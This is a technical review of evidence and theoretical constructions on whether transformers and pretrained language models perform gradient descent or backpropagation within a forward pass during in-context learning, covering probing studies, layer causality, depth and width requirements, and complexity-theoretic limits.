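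No published study seems to have looked for a hidden layer's error signals in a transformer trained on a nonlinear task, but earlier studies supply most of the method. Akyürek and colleagues compared their probes with a control task in which the weight vector never changes, so the transformer has nothing to learn from the prompt. Yang et al. trained control probes with fixed regression weights and tested them on random ones to measure how much a probe can recover from the inputs alone. The closest study of a nonlinear task is *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), which fits linear probes to each of 12 layers. Its labels are linear functions of a representation of x, so a transformer can learn the task without passing an error signal through a hidden layer.

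A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the transformer uses it. The last step is therefore to change an error signal and check the effect on the prediction. In the earlier network with one neuron per layer, s(1) is 3, which moves V(1) from 2 to 1.97. Overwriting s(1) with −3 should move V(1) to 2.03 and raise the new prediction for x = 1 from 5.87 to 6.05. If the transformer used fixed features, we would not expect its prediction to change by this amount.

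The method should first be tried on transformers that run backpropagation by design. The construction of Wu and colleagues stores each error signal in its own slot, where a probe should find it easily. In the two-layer construction of Bai and colleagues, the hidden error signal exists only as a sum of attention weights across many heads. Probes of the token vectors could miss it, so the test should also include the attention weights.

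## Pretrained language models and the gradient descent hypothesis

Language models learn to use examples in a prompt even though they are trained mostly on ordinary prose, not lists of inputs and labels. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that these models also learn from a prompt by gradient descent. In their account, gradient descent trains the language model itself, whereas in the constructions described so far it trains a separate, smaller inner network. This difference matters for most of the evidence below.

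### Attention as a weight update

When gradient descent trains a linear layer with starting weights W₀, the change ΔW is a sum of error signals times inputs. With eᵢ as the error signal for example i multiplied by −η, the trained layer turns a new input x into:

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩

As in von Oswald and colleagues' construction for linear regression, linear attention can compute the last sum. Dai and colleagues take this known equivalence and apply it in reverse. They remove softmax from a language model's attention and separate the tokens of the examples from those of the question. For a question token h, the attention output becomes:

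(W₀ + Σᵢ (U hᵢ)(K hᵢ)ᵀ) Q h

The sum is over the example tokens, and W₀ is the same kind of sum over the question's tokens. The examples therefore act like a weight update, and Dai and colleagues call the vectors U hᵢ "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it gives no reason to regard U hᵢ as the gradient of anything. Von Oswald and colleagues chose U in their construction so that the values would be prediction errors. Here U can be any matrix, even a random one, and U hᵢ need not depend on a label or a prediction. The equation also covers just one attention layer, so there is no hidden layer for an error signal to pass through. Dai and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuning obtains its gradients by backpropagation, while in-context learning produces meta-gradients by forward computation.

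### Measuring similarity to fine-tuning

The experiments are more relevant to real models than the equation is. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples, in the same order, with one gradient step per example. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

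In-context learning correctly answered 86% of the questions that the smaller model got right only after fine-tuning. This is limited evidence that the two methods agree, because any method that answers most questions correctly will score well on this measure. On SST2, a set of film reviews, in-context learning correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that the model got right only after fine-tuning.

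Three other measures looked inside the models:

- The cosine similarity between the changes that the two methods made to the attention outputs was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. For random changes it was about 0.
- The attention weights within the question resembled those of in-context learning more after fine-tuning than before, with a similarity of 0.44 instead of 0.34 in the smaller model.
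- The two methods ranked the example tokens by attention in a somewhat similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.2.

Dai and colleagues also added a running average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. Mean accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as further support for the hypothesis, but the running average also gives recent tokens more weight, and they acknowledge that this can help language models for other reasons.

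Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found problems with these measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can create similarity where there is none. Suppose z is the output without examples, and two unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as z, are added to it separately. Both sums are twice as long as z, so after rescaling and subtraction, both differences contain the component −z/(2‖z‖). Their cosine similarity is then 0.25, higher than either of the reported averages. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

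The measure for attention weights had a different problem, because it compared the weights themselves rather than how much they had changed. Deutch and colleagues corrected both measures and applied them to untrained models, which cannot learn in context. The table gives averages over the five datasets for which they report this comparison.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
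|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity in attention outputs clearly does not come from a learned algorithm, and may arise simply because both procedures pass the same example text through the same weights. The evidence from attention weights is less clear. The trained model has the highest average similarity, but an untrained one equals or beats it on two of the five datasets.

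### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also give a more basic reason why a language model cannot be fine-tuning itself by ordinary gradient descent. Take a model with 24 layers. To fine-tune layer 5 on an example, a programmer has to:

1. run the example through all 24 layers and compare the prediction with the label;
2. pass the error signal down from layer 24 to layer 6, using the weights of those layers;
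3. combine the signal that reaches layer 5 with that layer's input to get the gradient;
4. change layer 5 and run the question through the new model.

In a forward pass, layer 5 processes the question by attending to the example tokens' vectors as they stand after layer 4. Layers 6 to 24 have not contributed to those vectors, so the examples can affect the output of layer 5 only through what the first five layers compute. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

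Changing the weights in layer 20 generally changes the fine-tuning gradient for layer 5, but it does not change how the examples affect layer 5 in a forward pass. This is also true for later tokens in the prompt, because their layer 5 attends to representations of the examples computed from the output of layer 4. Information from later layers reaches earlier layers only when the model generates a token and then processes it as input.

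The lower layers could in principle contain an approximate copy of the upper layers and calculate the upper layers' error signals in advance. But the model would then be simulating a separate network, as in the constructions, and that copy would have to fit into very few layers.

Layer causality rules out backpropagation through the language model's own layers but permits it through a smaller network held in the model's activations, because the inner network's layers need not correspond to the outer transformer's. In the eight-layer example of Wu and colleagues' construction, outer layer 5 computes the error signal for the inner network's second layer and outer layer 6 computes the error signal for its first, so no outer layer depends on a layer above it. Deutch and colleagues mention TinT, a transformer that fine-tunes a smaller transformer, as an example, but say they know of no sign that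 real models do this.

They also tested a form of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. Each layer predicts the next token by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to that layer's attention output. The difference between this prediction and the actual token is used to update only that layer. On the same five datasets, the similarity to in-context learning rose to about 0.17 for the attention outputs and 0.32 for the attention weights, higher than any of the averages in the table.

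These scores are still low, and the comparison lacks a control that applies layer-causal training to an untrained model. The layer-causal updates were also much larger than the ordinary ones, which could have affected the scores. Even a close match would not be evidence of backpropagation, because this procedure passes no error signal between layers.

### Example order and fine-tuning in LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against both versions of the hypothesis, the one about the language model itself and the one about an implicit smaller model. One of their arguments is that the order of the examples affects a language model's output, whereas it makes no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the gradients of all examples. They put eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles, in ten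 different orders and measured how much the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B varied. The probabilities varied more than when the same model was fine-tuned on the examples by gradient descent, including variants of gradient descent that process the examples one at a time.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on the order of the examples when it processes them one at a time, as in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues had already tested such variants, but they did not test gradient descent on an inner network under a causal mask. Under that mask, an early example cannot attend to later ones, so its error in the second layer reflects only part of the data.

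Sensitivity to the order of examples is compatible with an approximate form of inner gradient descent. If the second label in this report's earlier linear-regression example is 6 instead of 4, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 6), and two exact gradient steps predict 6.3 for x = 3 in either order. With a causal mask, the same two attention layers predict 6.66 if (1, 2) comes first and 6.54 if (2, 6) does. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models with a causal mask are more sensitive to order than models that read the whole prompt in both directions, and suggests that the mask is the cause.

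Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed matrices are much sparser than real ones. At LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald and colleagues' query and key matrices would be zero. This argument is weaker than it seems because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors fills the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what a linear-attention layer computes. A better test would compare properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrices.

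Their main experiment compared the predictions of LLaMA-7B after in-context learning and after fine-tuning on one to eight examples from four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, for 200 passes through the examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

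This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. The low overlap in top tokens is weaker evidence, because Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little overlap, even though both models in each pair were trained by gradient descent. The experiment also provides little evidence about an inner network, because fine-tuning a value matrix changes the language model's own weights, whereas in the constructions the weights that change are in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every possible sub-model.

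### Familiar tasks and new ones

A model might use the examples only to recognise a task it already knows. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea against meta-learning, in which the model has acquired a general learning algorithm. The experiments used LLaMA2 models and three text classification datasets.

First, they replaced the label words with arbitrary tokens, so a positive review might be labeled with an unrelated word instead of "positive". Given enough examples, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored over 80% on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall). Since this version of the task is very unlikely to occur in the training text, the model must do more than select a task it has seen.

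Next, Li and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the tokens of the input text with others according to a fixed mapping. They argue that a model with a general learning algorithm should learn this version just as easily. But the model's accuracy stayed near or below chance, however many examples the prompt contained. Logistic regression on token counts scored about 50% with the same examples, compared with 41% for random guessing, so the task was at least partly learnable.

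The result rules out a learner that starts from scratch, but not gradient descent on features acquired in training. Those features would be of little use on scrambled text, so an inner network that relied on them would fail too. The fair comparison would be to fine-tune the language model itself on the scrambled examples. If that also failed, the experiment would not distinguish gradient descent from other ways of using what the model learned in training.

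Another experiment removed the text and asked the model to map each label word to an arbitrary token. The correct pair always appeared among the 32 examples, so the model only had to look it up. Linear regression trained by gradient descent on the model's token embeddings solved this task almost perfectly. LLaMA2-70B scored 93% to 94% on three of the datasets but only 60% on DBpedia, which has many more classes. This gap is evidence against the model using that particular algorithm. Li and colleagues also report that the two methods' scores on DBpedia are uncorrelated across 500 random mappings, but this isn't further evidence, because linear regression averaged 99.9% and its scores hardly varied.

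They favour a third explanation, the structured task hypothesis, in which the model combines several tasks it has already learned. It could classify a review as positive and then translate "positive" into the arbitrary token. As this predicts, the model did better on mappings that were easier for it to learn separately, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42. Natural mappings were also easier. With synonyms instead of arbitrary tokens, the score on DBpedia rose from 60% to 96%. The evidence supports composition as part of the explanation, but does not show how the model selects the right combination.

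### Context as a change to the MLP

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the context in a prompt has exactly the same effect as a change to the weights of an MLP. Unlike the equation of Dai and colleagues, this result also holds for softmax attention. Consider one token and one layer, for now without residual connections. Let a be the attention output when the token stands alone, and a_C the output when the context comes before it. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by W₁. To get the same result without the context, we need a change ΔW such that:

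(W₁ + ΔW)a = W₁a_C

Subtracting W₁a from both sides leaves ΔW a = W₁(a_C − a). One solution is:

ΔW = W₁(a_C − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

When this matrix multiplies a, the factor aᵀa cancels ‖a‖², which leaves W₁(a_C − a) as required. The matrix has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row. For example, if W₁ = (1, 1), a = (1, 2) and a_C = (3, 1), then W₁a is 3 and W₁a_C is 4. The formula gives ΔW = (0.2, 0.4), and the new weights (1.2, 1.4) map a to 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.

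The derivation requires only that a is not zero, regardless of how attention produced a_C or whether the context contains examples. The identity holds for random text, for an untrained model, and when another kind of layer replaces attention. It would hold both for a transformer that runs backpropagation on an inner network and for one that ignores the labels, so it cannot be evidence for either.

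The update is not unique either. In the example, ΔW = (1, 0) also works, and Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest solution. The update also depends on the query, because a and a_C do, and computing it requires the attention output with the full context. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never performs this update. They call it implicit because the outputs are the same as if it had.

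Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of adding context tokens one at a time as a form of gradient descent. Any sequence of weights can be described this way, even a sequence of random matrices. If a step changes the weights by G, we can define the loss L(W) = −⟨G, W⟩/η, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Its gradient is −G/η, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by exactly G. They concede in a remark that the gradient form follows from the algebra, and argue that the interesting part is the content of each step, which measures how much a new token changes the attention output.

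Their experiments test more than the identity. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning the MLP, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. They also fitted a single update to many queries, and it worked better on new queries the more queries they used to fit it. This is more informative than finding a separate update for each query, because if a model had really trained an inner network on the examples, the same trained weights would work for every query. However, any method that extracts the regression weights from the prompt, including least squares, would also show this property.

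Two later papers extend the identity to more realistic models. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend it to every token position and layer, and to models with residual connections and layer normalisation. They let a and a_C be any two inputs to the MLP, which makes it especially clear that the result does not show that the model is learning. With residual connections, the output bias also has to change, because part of the context's effect bypasses the MLP.

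Models such as Gemma and Llama have no such bias, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, change the scale factors of a normalisation layer instead. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 models, computed new weights for every generated token, and obtained nearly the same output probabilities as with the prompt. Their algorithm finds these weights by first running the original model with the full context and recording the result of each layer. This reproduces the context's effect but doesn't explain how the model used the context.

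### Algorithms for hidden Markov data

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closest to looking for a specific learning algorithm inside a language model. They gave twelve pretrained models sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random according to fixed probabilities, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The language model receives only the symbols and has to predict the next one.

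No single algorithm matched the language models' predictions on all 75 such processes. One candidate was a linear predictor on the last n symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence so far. Others used products of recent symbols or statistics about pairs and triples of symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues prove that a transformer can implement each of these candidates. Their proof for gradient descent covers logistic regression on fixed features of recent symbols, which has one layer of trained weights and no hidden layer to backpropagate through.

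The researchers then searched the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B for the quantities that each algorithm would compute. They used linear probes to decode these quantities from the directions in which the activations vary most. To test whether the model uses them, they overwrote the activations with values from another sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. A test for inner backpropagation would need the same two steps, probing and intervention.

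The second step, overwriting what the probes had read, was essential. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probes could easily read the prediction of a simple method that uses only the latest symbol, but overwriting that prediction had almost no effect. The same intervention worked well when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes could read the best possible estimate of the hidden state, but even replacing the entire activation vector at one position did not steer the model's prediction.

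In Qwen, overwriting the predictions of the n-symbol method had the strongest effect across both kinds of process. Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models seem to learn approximations that resemble gradient descent and use a limited window of recent symbols. The evidence is better for the limited window than for gradient descent, because the interventions changed the method's predictions, which would look much the same if ridge regression had fitted the weights.

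The fitted weights would be a better target for an intervention. Probes could recover them fairly accurately in the early layers, less accurately in the middle and accurately again in the last third of the model. This pattern doesn't fit one gradient step per layer, which should make the weights steadily more accurate with depth. Intervening on the weights and then checking the predictions for several different recent symbols could show whether the model uses the weights.

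## Depth, size and assumptions compared

Layer causality rules out backpropagation through a language model's own layers, but not through a smaller inner network in its activations. Whether the inner network would fit into a real model depends on the depth and width the constructions need. In the table, N is the number of layers in the inner network.

| Construction | Inner model | Outer layers per step | Location of the inner weights | Attention and non-standard parts | Gradient | Outer weights |
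|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* | Linear | 1 | None; tokens hold residuals | Linear | Exact | Explicit |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Linear | About 9 per example | Copied from token to token | Softmax | Approximate | Explicit |
| Bai and colleagues, ridge regression | Linear | 1 | Every token | ReLU | Exact | Explicit |
| Zhang and Cao | Logistic | 1 | One token | Softmax | Exact, normalised | Explicit |
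| Giannou and colleagues | One hidden layer | 13 per instruction | Memory tokens, one copy | Softmax; loop, program in the prompt | Approximate | Explicit |
| Bai and colleagues, neural network | One hidden layer | 2 | Every token | ReLU | Approximate | Explicit except for the ReLU sums |
| Wang and colleagues | N layers | About N²/2 | Every token | ReLU, sigmoid and others, not softmax | Approximate | Explicit except for the sums |
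| Wu and colleagues, ReLU theorem | N layers | 2N + 4 | Every token | ReLU; element-wise multiplication layers | Approximate | Explicit except for the ReLU sums |
| Wu and colleagues, softmax theorem | Any model with a smooth enough loss | 4 | Every token | Softmax | Approximate | Existence only |
| Panigrahi and colleagues (TinT) | Transformer | Several per inner layer | Prefix tokens, one matrix at a time | Linear and softmax; new prefix in each layer, two-way attention | Approximate, some terms omitted | Explicit, built and run |

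Most constructions for networks with hidden layers keep the inner weights in the token vectors and repeat one block of layers for each gradient step. The block runs the inner forward and backward passes, then uses attention to average the gradient over the examples and write the update. Wang and colleagues use a different order, working upwards from the lowest inner layer, and the looped program handles one example at a time.

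Bai and colleagues count an attention sublayer and an MLP together as one layer, whereas Wu and colleagues count them as two. For N = 2, Bai and colleagues therefore use four sublayers and Wu and colleagues use eight. Bai and colleagues need one fewer because their inner network has no activation function at the output, so a single attention sublayer covers both inner layers. They avoid three more by computing the slopes and error signals within the scores of the update sublayer, but this requires many more heads.

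Only the linear and logistic models get exact gradients. For the squared loss, the derivative s − t equals 2ReLU((s − t)/2) − 2ReLU(−(s − t)/2), so Bai and colleagues can run gradient descent for ridge regression with three heads per layer and no approximation error. Wu and colleagues' transformer evaluates an exact gradient formula with approximate activations and slopes, though they list exact gradient descent among their advantages over TinT. Their advantage is that more heads can make the error as small as desired, while TinT at any size leaves out the gradient through the attention scores. N of their 2N + 4 layers use raw scores, as linear attention does, though they consider their attention closer to practice than TinT's linear attention.

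### Fitting the inner network into a real model

When every token holds a full copy of the inner weights, the width of the token vectors limits the size of the inner network. For an inner network with N = 6 layers, d = 20 inputs and outputs, and K = 20 neurons per hidden layer, the construction of Wu and colleagues needs 2dK + (N − 2)K² = 800 + 1,600 = 2,400 slots for the weights. The activations, slopes and error signals take 120 slots each, the loss derivative takes 20, and the example with its two constants takes 42. Each token vector therefore needs 2,822 slots.

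Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 61 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and token vectors of 7,168 numbers. The inner network would fit in this model, but with six layers and d = K it could have at most 32 neurons per layer, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Experiments on in-context learning use much smaller transformers. Those that Wu and colleagues trained have 12 layers and token vectors of 256 numbers. Their six-layer baseline networks, with 200 neurons per hidden layer, have about 164,000 weights.

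Most of this storage is duplicated. A prompt with 20 examples and a query holds 21 copies of the weights, or 50,400 numbers. The looped program would store the same network once, as 120 columns of 20 numbers. Storing a single copy allows narrower tokens but requires two-way attention, as in TinT.

Depth is a tighter limit than width. One gradient step on the six-layer network takes 16 outer layers, or 13 in the shortened version with 2N + 1 standard layers. Setting the starting weights takes one more layer and the final prediction takes six, so 61 layers have room for three steps, or four in the shortened version.

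Even linear regression can need more than 61 layers. In Bai and colleagues' ridge regression result, the bound on the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/(2κ)) per layer, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For κ = 10, reducing the distance to a thousandth of its initial value takes about 138 layers by this bound, and about 66 by a direct calculation for the direction that converges most slowly.

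The construction needs far fewer heads if the MLP, rather than attention, approximates the sigmoid and its slope. When attention does the approximating, with 20 ReLUs per function, each layer of the inner forward pass needs 400 heads and the slopes need 2,400. Alternatively, two heads per neuron can compute the pre-activations exactly and the MLP can then apply the sigmoid and its slope, which takes 40 heads and about 800 MLP units. The update needs 240 heads, which can be spread over four layers. With at most 64 heads per layer, a gradient step still takes 16 layers.

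Kimi K2 would not need the special multiplication layer either. Like many current language models, it has gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same token vector. One of the two passes through SiLU(t) = tσ(t), and two such units give an exact product:

b · SiLU(a) − b · SiLU(−a) = ab

Wu and colleagues state that attention and MLPs cannot multiply two numbers within a token, which is true of MLPs with plain ReLUs but not of gated MLPs.

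By these counts, Kimi K2, a language model from 2025, is large enough for only about three gradient steps on a six-layer network with 20 neurons per layer. It also uses softmax attention and normalisation layers, and none of the constructions with explicit weights for N-layer feed-forward networks covers these.

### Why a fixed depth is probably not enough

The construction of Wu and colleagues gets deeper as N grows, and complexity theory suggests that any construction of reasonable size must do the same. The argument treats a transformer as a circuit of logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate checks whether most of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the known result that one forward pass is in TC0 if the transformer has a fixed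 number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the prompt length. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the precision is also constant, the transformer stays within the smaller class AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

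A deep inner network, on the other hand, can act as any circuit. If its values are 0 and 1, one ReLU neuron is enough for each gate:

AND(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1),  NOT(a) = ReLU(1 − a)

Another neuron, ReLU(a) = a, carries a value to the next layer, and an input fixed at 1 supplies the constants. A circuit with N levels therefore becomes a network with N layers. Sigmoids also work, because σ(20a + 20b − 30) gives AND with an error below 0.0001 even if both inputs are off by 0.0001, so errors do not build up from layer to layer.

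Suppose a prompt contains the weights of such a network, an input, and the label 0. With the squared loss and no activation function at the output, the gradient for the output's bias is the prediction minus the label, which equals the circuit's output because the label is 0. A transformer that takes one gradient step has therefore evaluated the circuit. An approximate gradient is enough if its error is below ½, because it still distinguishes 0 from 1.

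Evaluating a circuit given as input is P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time (the class P) can be translated into it. If a transformer of one fixed depth and polynomial size could take a gradient step for every N, TC0 would contain all of P. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but the question was still open when *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) listed the separation of TC0 from P among the unproven assumptions behind such results. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) also relied on standard conjectures for its limits on fixed depth. A proof that TC0 is smaller than P would make the depth limit for inner networks unconditional.

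The limit concerns growth in N and does not restrict any particular N. For N = 6, 16 layers per step is a fixed depth, and no complexity conjecture rules it out. The constructions also assume exact real numbers, so the TC0 result does not apply to them directly. It applies once the transformer rounds its numbers, as every transformer does in practice.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, for a task that resembles running a deep network. The prompt lists L functions as tables, and the transformer has to apply them one after another. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do this with very few parameters, while one with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length n. However, the theorem rules out L layers only if the number of heads times the head dimension times the bits of precision is at most n to the power 2^(−4L). For L = 2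 and a million tokens, that is about 1.06, so the theorem doesn't constrain any practical model. The result also depends on the causal mask, since about log L layers are enough without it.

A similar shortcut exists for half of the inner computation. Once the forward pass has fixed the slopes, the backward pass is a product of matrices:

s(1) = M(1) M(2) ⋯ M(N−1) s(N),  where M(j) = diag(r′(z(j))) V(j+1)ᵀ

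A transformer could multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For N = 64, six rounds replace 63 successive steps, and the other error signals can be computed in the same rounds. This takes more computation, because each round multiplies K × K matrices for every example instead of a matrix and a vector. The forward pass can't be regrouped this way because an activation function stands between each matrix and the next. So the 2N in the layer count could probably fall to N plus a multiple of log N, but removing the N is unlikely to be possible, given the complexity argument.

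### Four softmax layers, loops and chains of thought

The softmax theorem uses only four layers per gradient step for any N, which is consistent with this limit because the theorem does not bound the width of its lookup table by a polynomial. With ten grid values per weight, each additional inner layer of 20 neurons multiplies the number of possible prompts by 10⁴⁰⁰. The theorem also provides a new set of outer weights for each N. Merrill and Sabharwal find a similar trade-off for regular languages, where a transformer of fixed depth needs a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

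Looping adds depth without adding weights, provided the number of loops can grow. A transformer looped a constant number of times stays within TC0, as He and colleagues show. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer whose number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language and decide whether two points in a graph are connected. They estimate that 32 layers are enough to recognise regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to 440,000.

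Those problems have shortcuts like the one for the backward pass. For the forward pass of an arbitrary N-layer network, the natural design uses one loop per inner layer, so a gradient step would take about 2N loops. Like the looped program of Giannou and colleagues, this design reduces the number of different layers but not the total depth.

A chain of thought also adds depth, because the model processes each token it has written before it writes the next. Li and colleagues prove that with T such tokens, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The token vectors only need to grow with the logarithm of the input length. In one of their experiments, chains of thought greatly improved the accuracy of shallow transformers on the circuit value problem.

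The number of tokens depends on the size of the circuit, not its depth. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1,450 gates in a simple design, so the general construction would write about 3.5 million tokens to run the 2,400-weight network on one example. A chain designed for this purpose could be much shorter, but a text model that writes out its new weights after each gradient step would still need more than 2,200 tokens to do so, because each weight takes 16 bits and a token from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries about 17.

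He and colleagues tested the effect of depth at finite lengths by training small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a group of 60 permutations. Models trained to write the running product solved every length tested, from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased this chain of intermediate products. Models without a chain succeeded only on short sequences, and those with more layers handled longer ones. Similarly, each additional outer layer would probably allow inner backpropagation through somewhat deeper networks or for more gradient steps, without a sharp boundary at a particular model size.

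### Layers designed to take gradient steps

Engineers can avoid most of these costs by building the gradient step into the architecture. Test-time training layers and Titans, two designs from 2024, do this. A test-time training layer keeps the weights W of a small inner model f as its memory. For each token vector h, it takes a gradient step and then applies the updated model:

W ← W − η∇‖f(Kh; W) − Uh‖²,  output f(Qh; W)

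The matrices Q, K and U play the same roles as in attention. The inner model can be linear or a two-layer MLP. Titans also uses an MLP as its memory and adds momentum and gradual forgetting to the update.

With an MLP inside, such a layer meets all four conditions for backpropagation in a forward pass. The software computes the gradient directly, so the layer doesn't need sums of ReLUs or special multiplication heads. The layer also stores the inner weights once, outside the token vectors, so the six-layer example would store 2,400 numbers instead of 50,400. The inner forward and backward passes still take about 2N successive operations, but within one outer layer. If the layer updates W after every token, the number of successive operations also grows with the length of the prompt, so the argument that a fixed-depth transformer is confined to TC0 no longer applies.

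Training such a model sets the matrices Q, K and U, and usually the starting weights, which together determine what the inner model learns to predict. The inner loss compares two projections of the same token, not a prediction with a user-supplied label. If each token contains an input and its label, training could make Kh select the input and Uh the label, and the inner model would then train on the prompt's examples. The success of these layers is evidence that gradient steps within a forward pass are useful, but not that ordinary transformers learn to perform them, because the designers built the algorithm into these layers.

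## What an existence proof says about a trained model

The theorems about inner networks with hidden layers share a common form:

there is a θ such that ‖TF_θ(P) − GD(P)‖ ≤ ε for every prompt P in a bounded set

Here θ stands for the outer transformer's weights, TF_θ(P) for its output on prompt P, and GD(P) for the result of training the inner network on the examples in P. Because θ comes before P, one set of weights has to work for every prompt, whatever its labels, which no experiment on a finite number of prompts could establish.

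However, a theorist chose this θ, and training may produce different weights. Huang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that an algorithm can find the constructed weights. A trained model could also make equally good predictions with a different circuit. The same algorithm can even have several constructions. One linear-attention layer can take a gradient step, and so can the longer chain of layers that Akyürek and colleagues designed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* notes that it is unclear whether training finds the weights for the longer chain. Even if researchers don't find one construction in a model, the model could still be running the algorithm in another way.

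A model can fail to learn a task even when it could easily express the solution. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) tests this with an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so the model only has to copy. According to the paper, hand-picked weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size, even if each token's vector has only two numbers. But training became harder as the vocabulary grew, though each symbol in the largest vocabulary still occurred about 300 times on average.

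*Mind The Gap* (2025) compares trained networks with networks whose weights are compiled from a program. Ordinary training fails to find the compiled solutions even for fairly simple problems, and it learns shallow parallel algorithms more easily than deep sequential ones. This suggests that training may struggle to find inner backpropagation, in which each error signal depends on the one before it. The construction that training has most clearly found, a single gradient step for linear regression, is shallow and parallel.

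Constructions may predict learning better when they resemble the models people train. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudokus. Theory that assumes softmax attention and rounded numbers matched the results better than theory with less realistic assumptions. For instance, going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although earlier theory suggested using more precise activations. This result, though from only one task, is a reason to give less weight to constructions that rely on ReLU attention and exact arithmetic. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes relating such theory to trained models as a central challenge.

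### What the constructions are good for

A single construction is enough to show that fixed weights and layers that run in only one direction don't prevent a transformer from backpropagating during a forward pass.

An existence proof does not refute the weaker claim that training is unlikely to find such an algorithm. The forum post *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* contains a draft argument that gradient descent should rarely discover looping optimization algorithms. Its author first took a paper on gradient descent in trained transformers as a refutation, then decided that a result about simplified one-layer models on very particular problems was too narrow to refute the argument. This seems right, since a single layer does not loop.

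A construction also gives an upper limit on the model size an algorithm requires. If the construction fits into a trained model, size doesn't prevent that model from implementing the algorithm. A model too small for it might still fit a more efficient construction, so only lower bounds, such as those from complexity theory, can rule the algorithm out.

For interpretability research, the most useful part is a list of quantities to look for and the order in which they should appear. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a construction in this way. They trained transformers to predict the next vector s(t+1) in sequences generated by dynamical systems. In the simplest case, each vector is a linear transformation of the previous one plus noise, and every sequence has its own random transformation. The construction fits a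 linear model Φ to the sequence so far by minimising:

L(Φ) = ½ Σₖ ‖s(k+1) − Φ s(k)‖²

To get close to the least-squares prediction with a single gradient step, a transformer first has to put each vector and its predecessor into the same token. Further layers then correct the inputs for differences in curvature before the gradient step.

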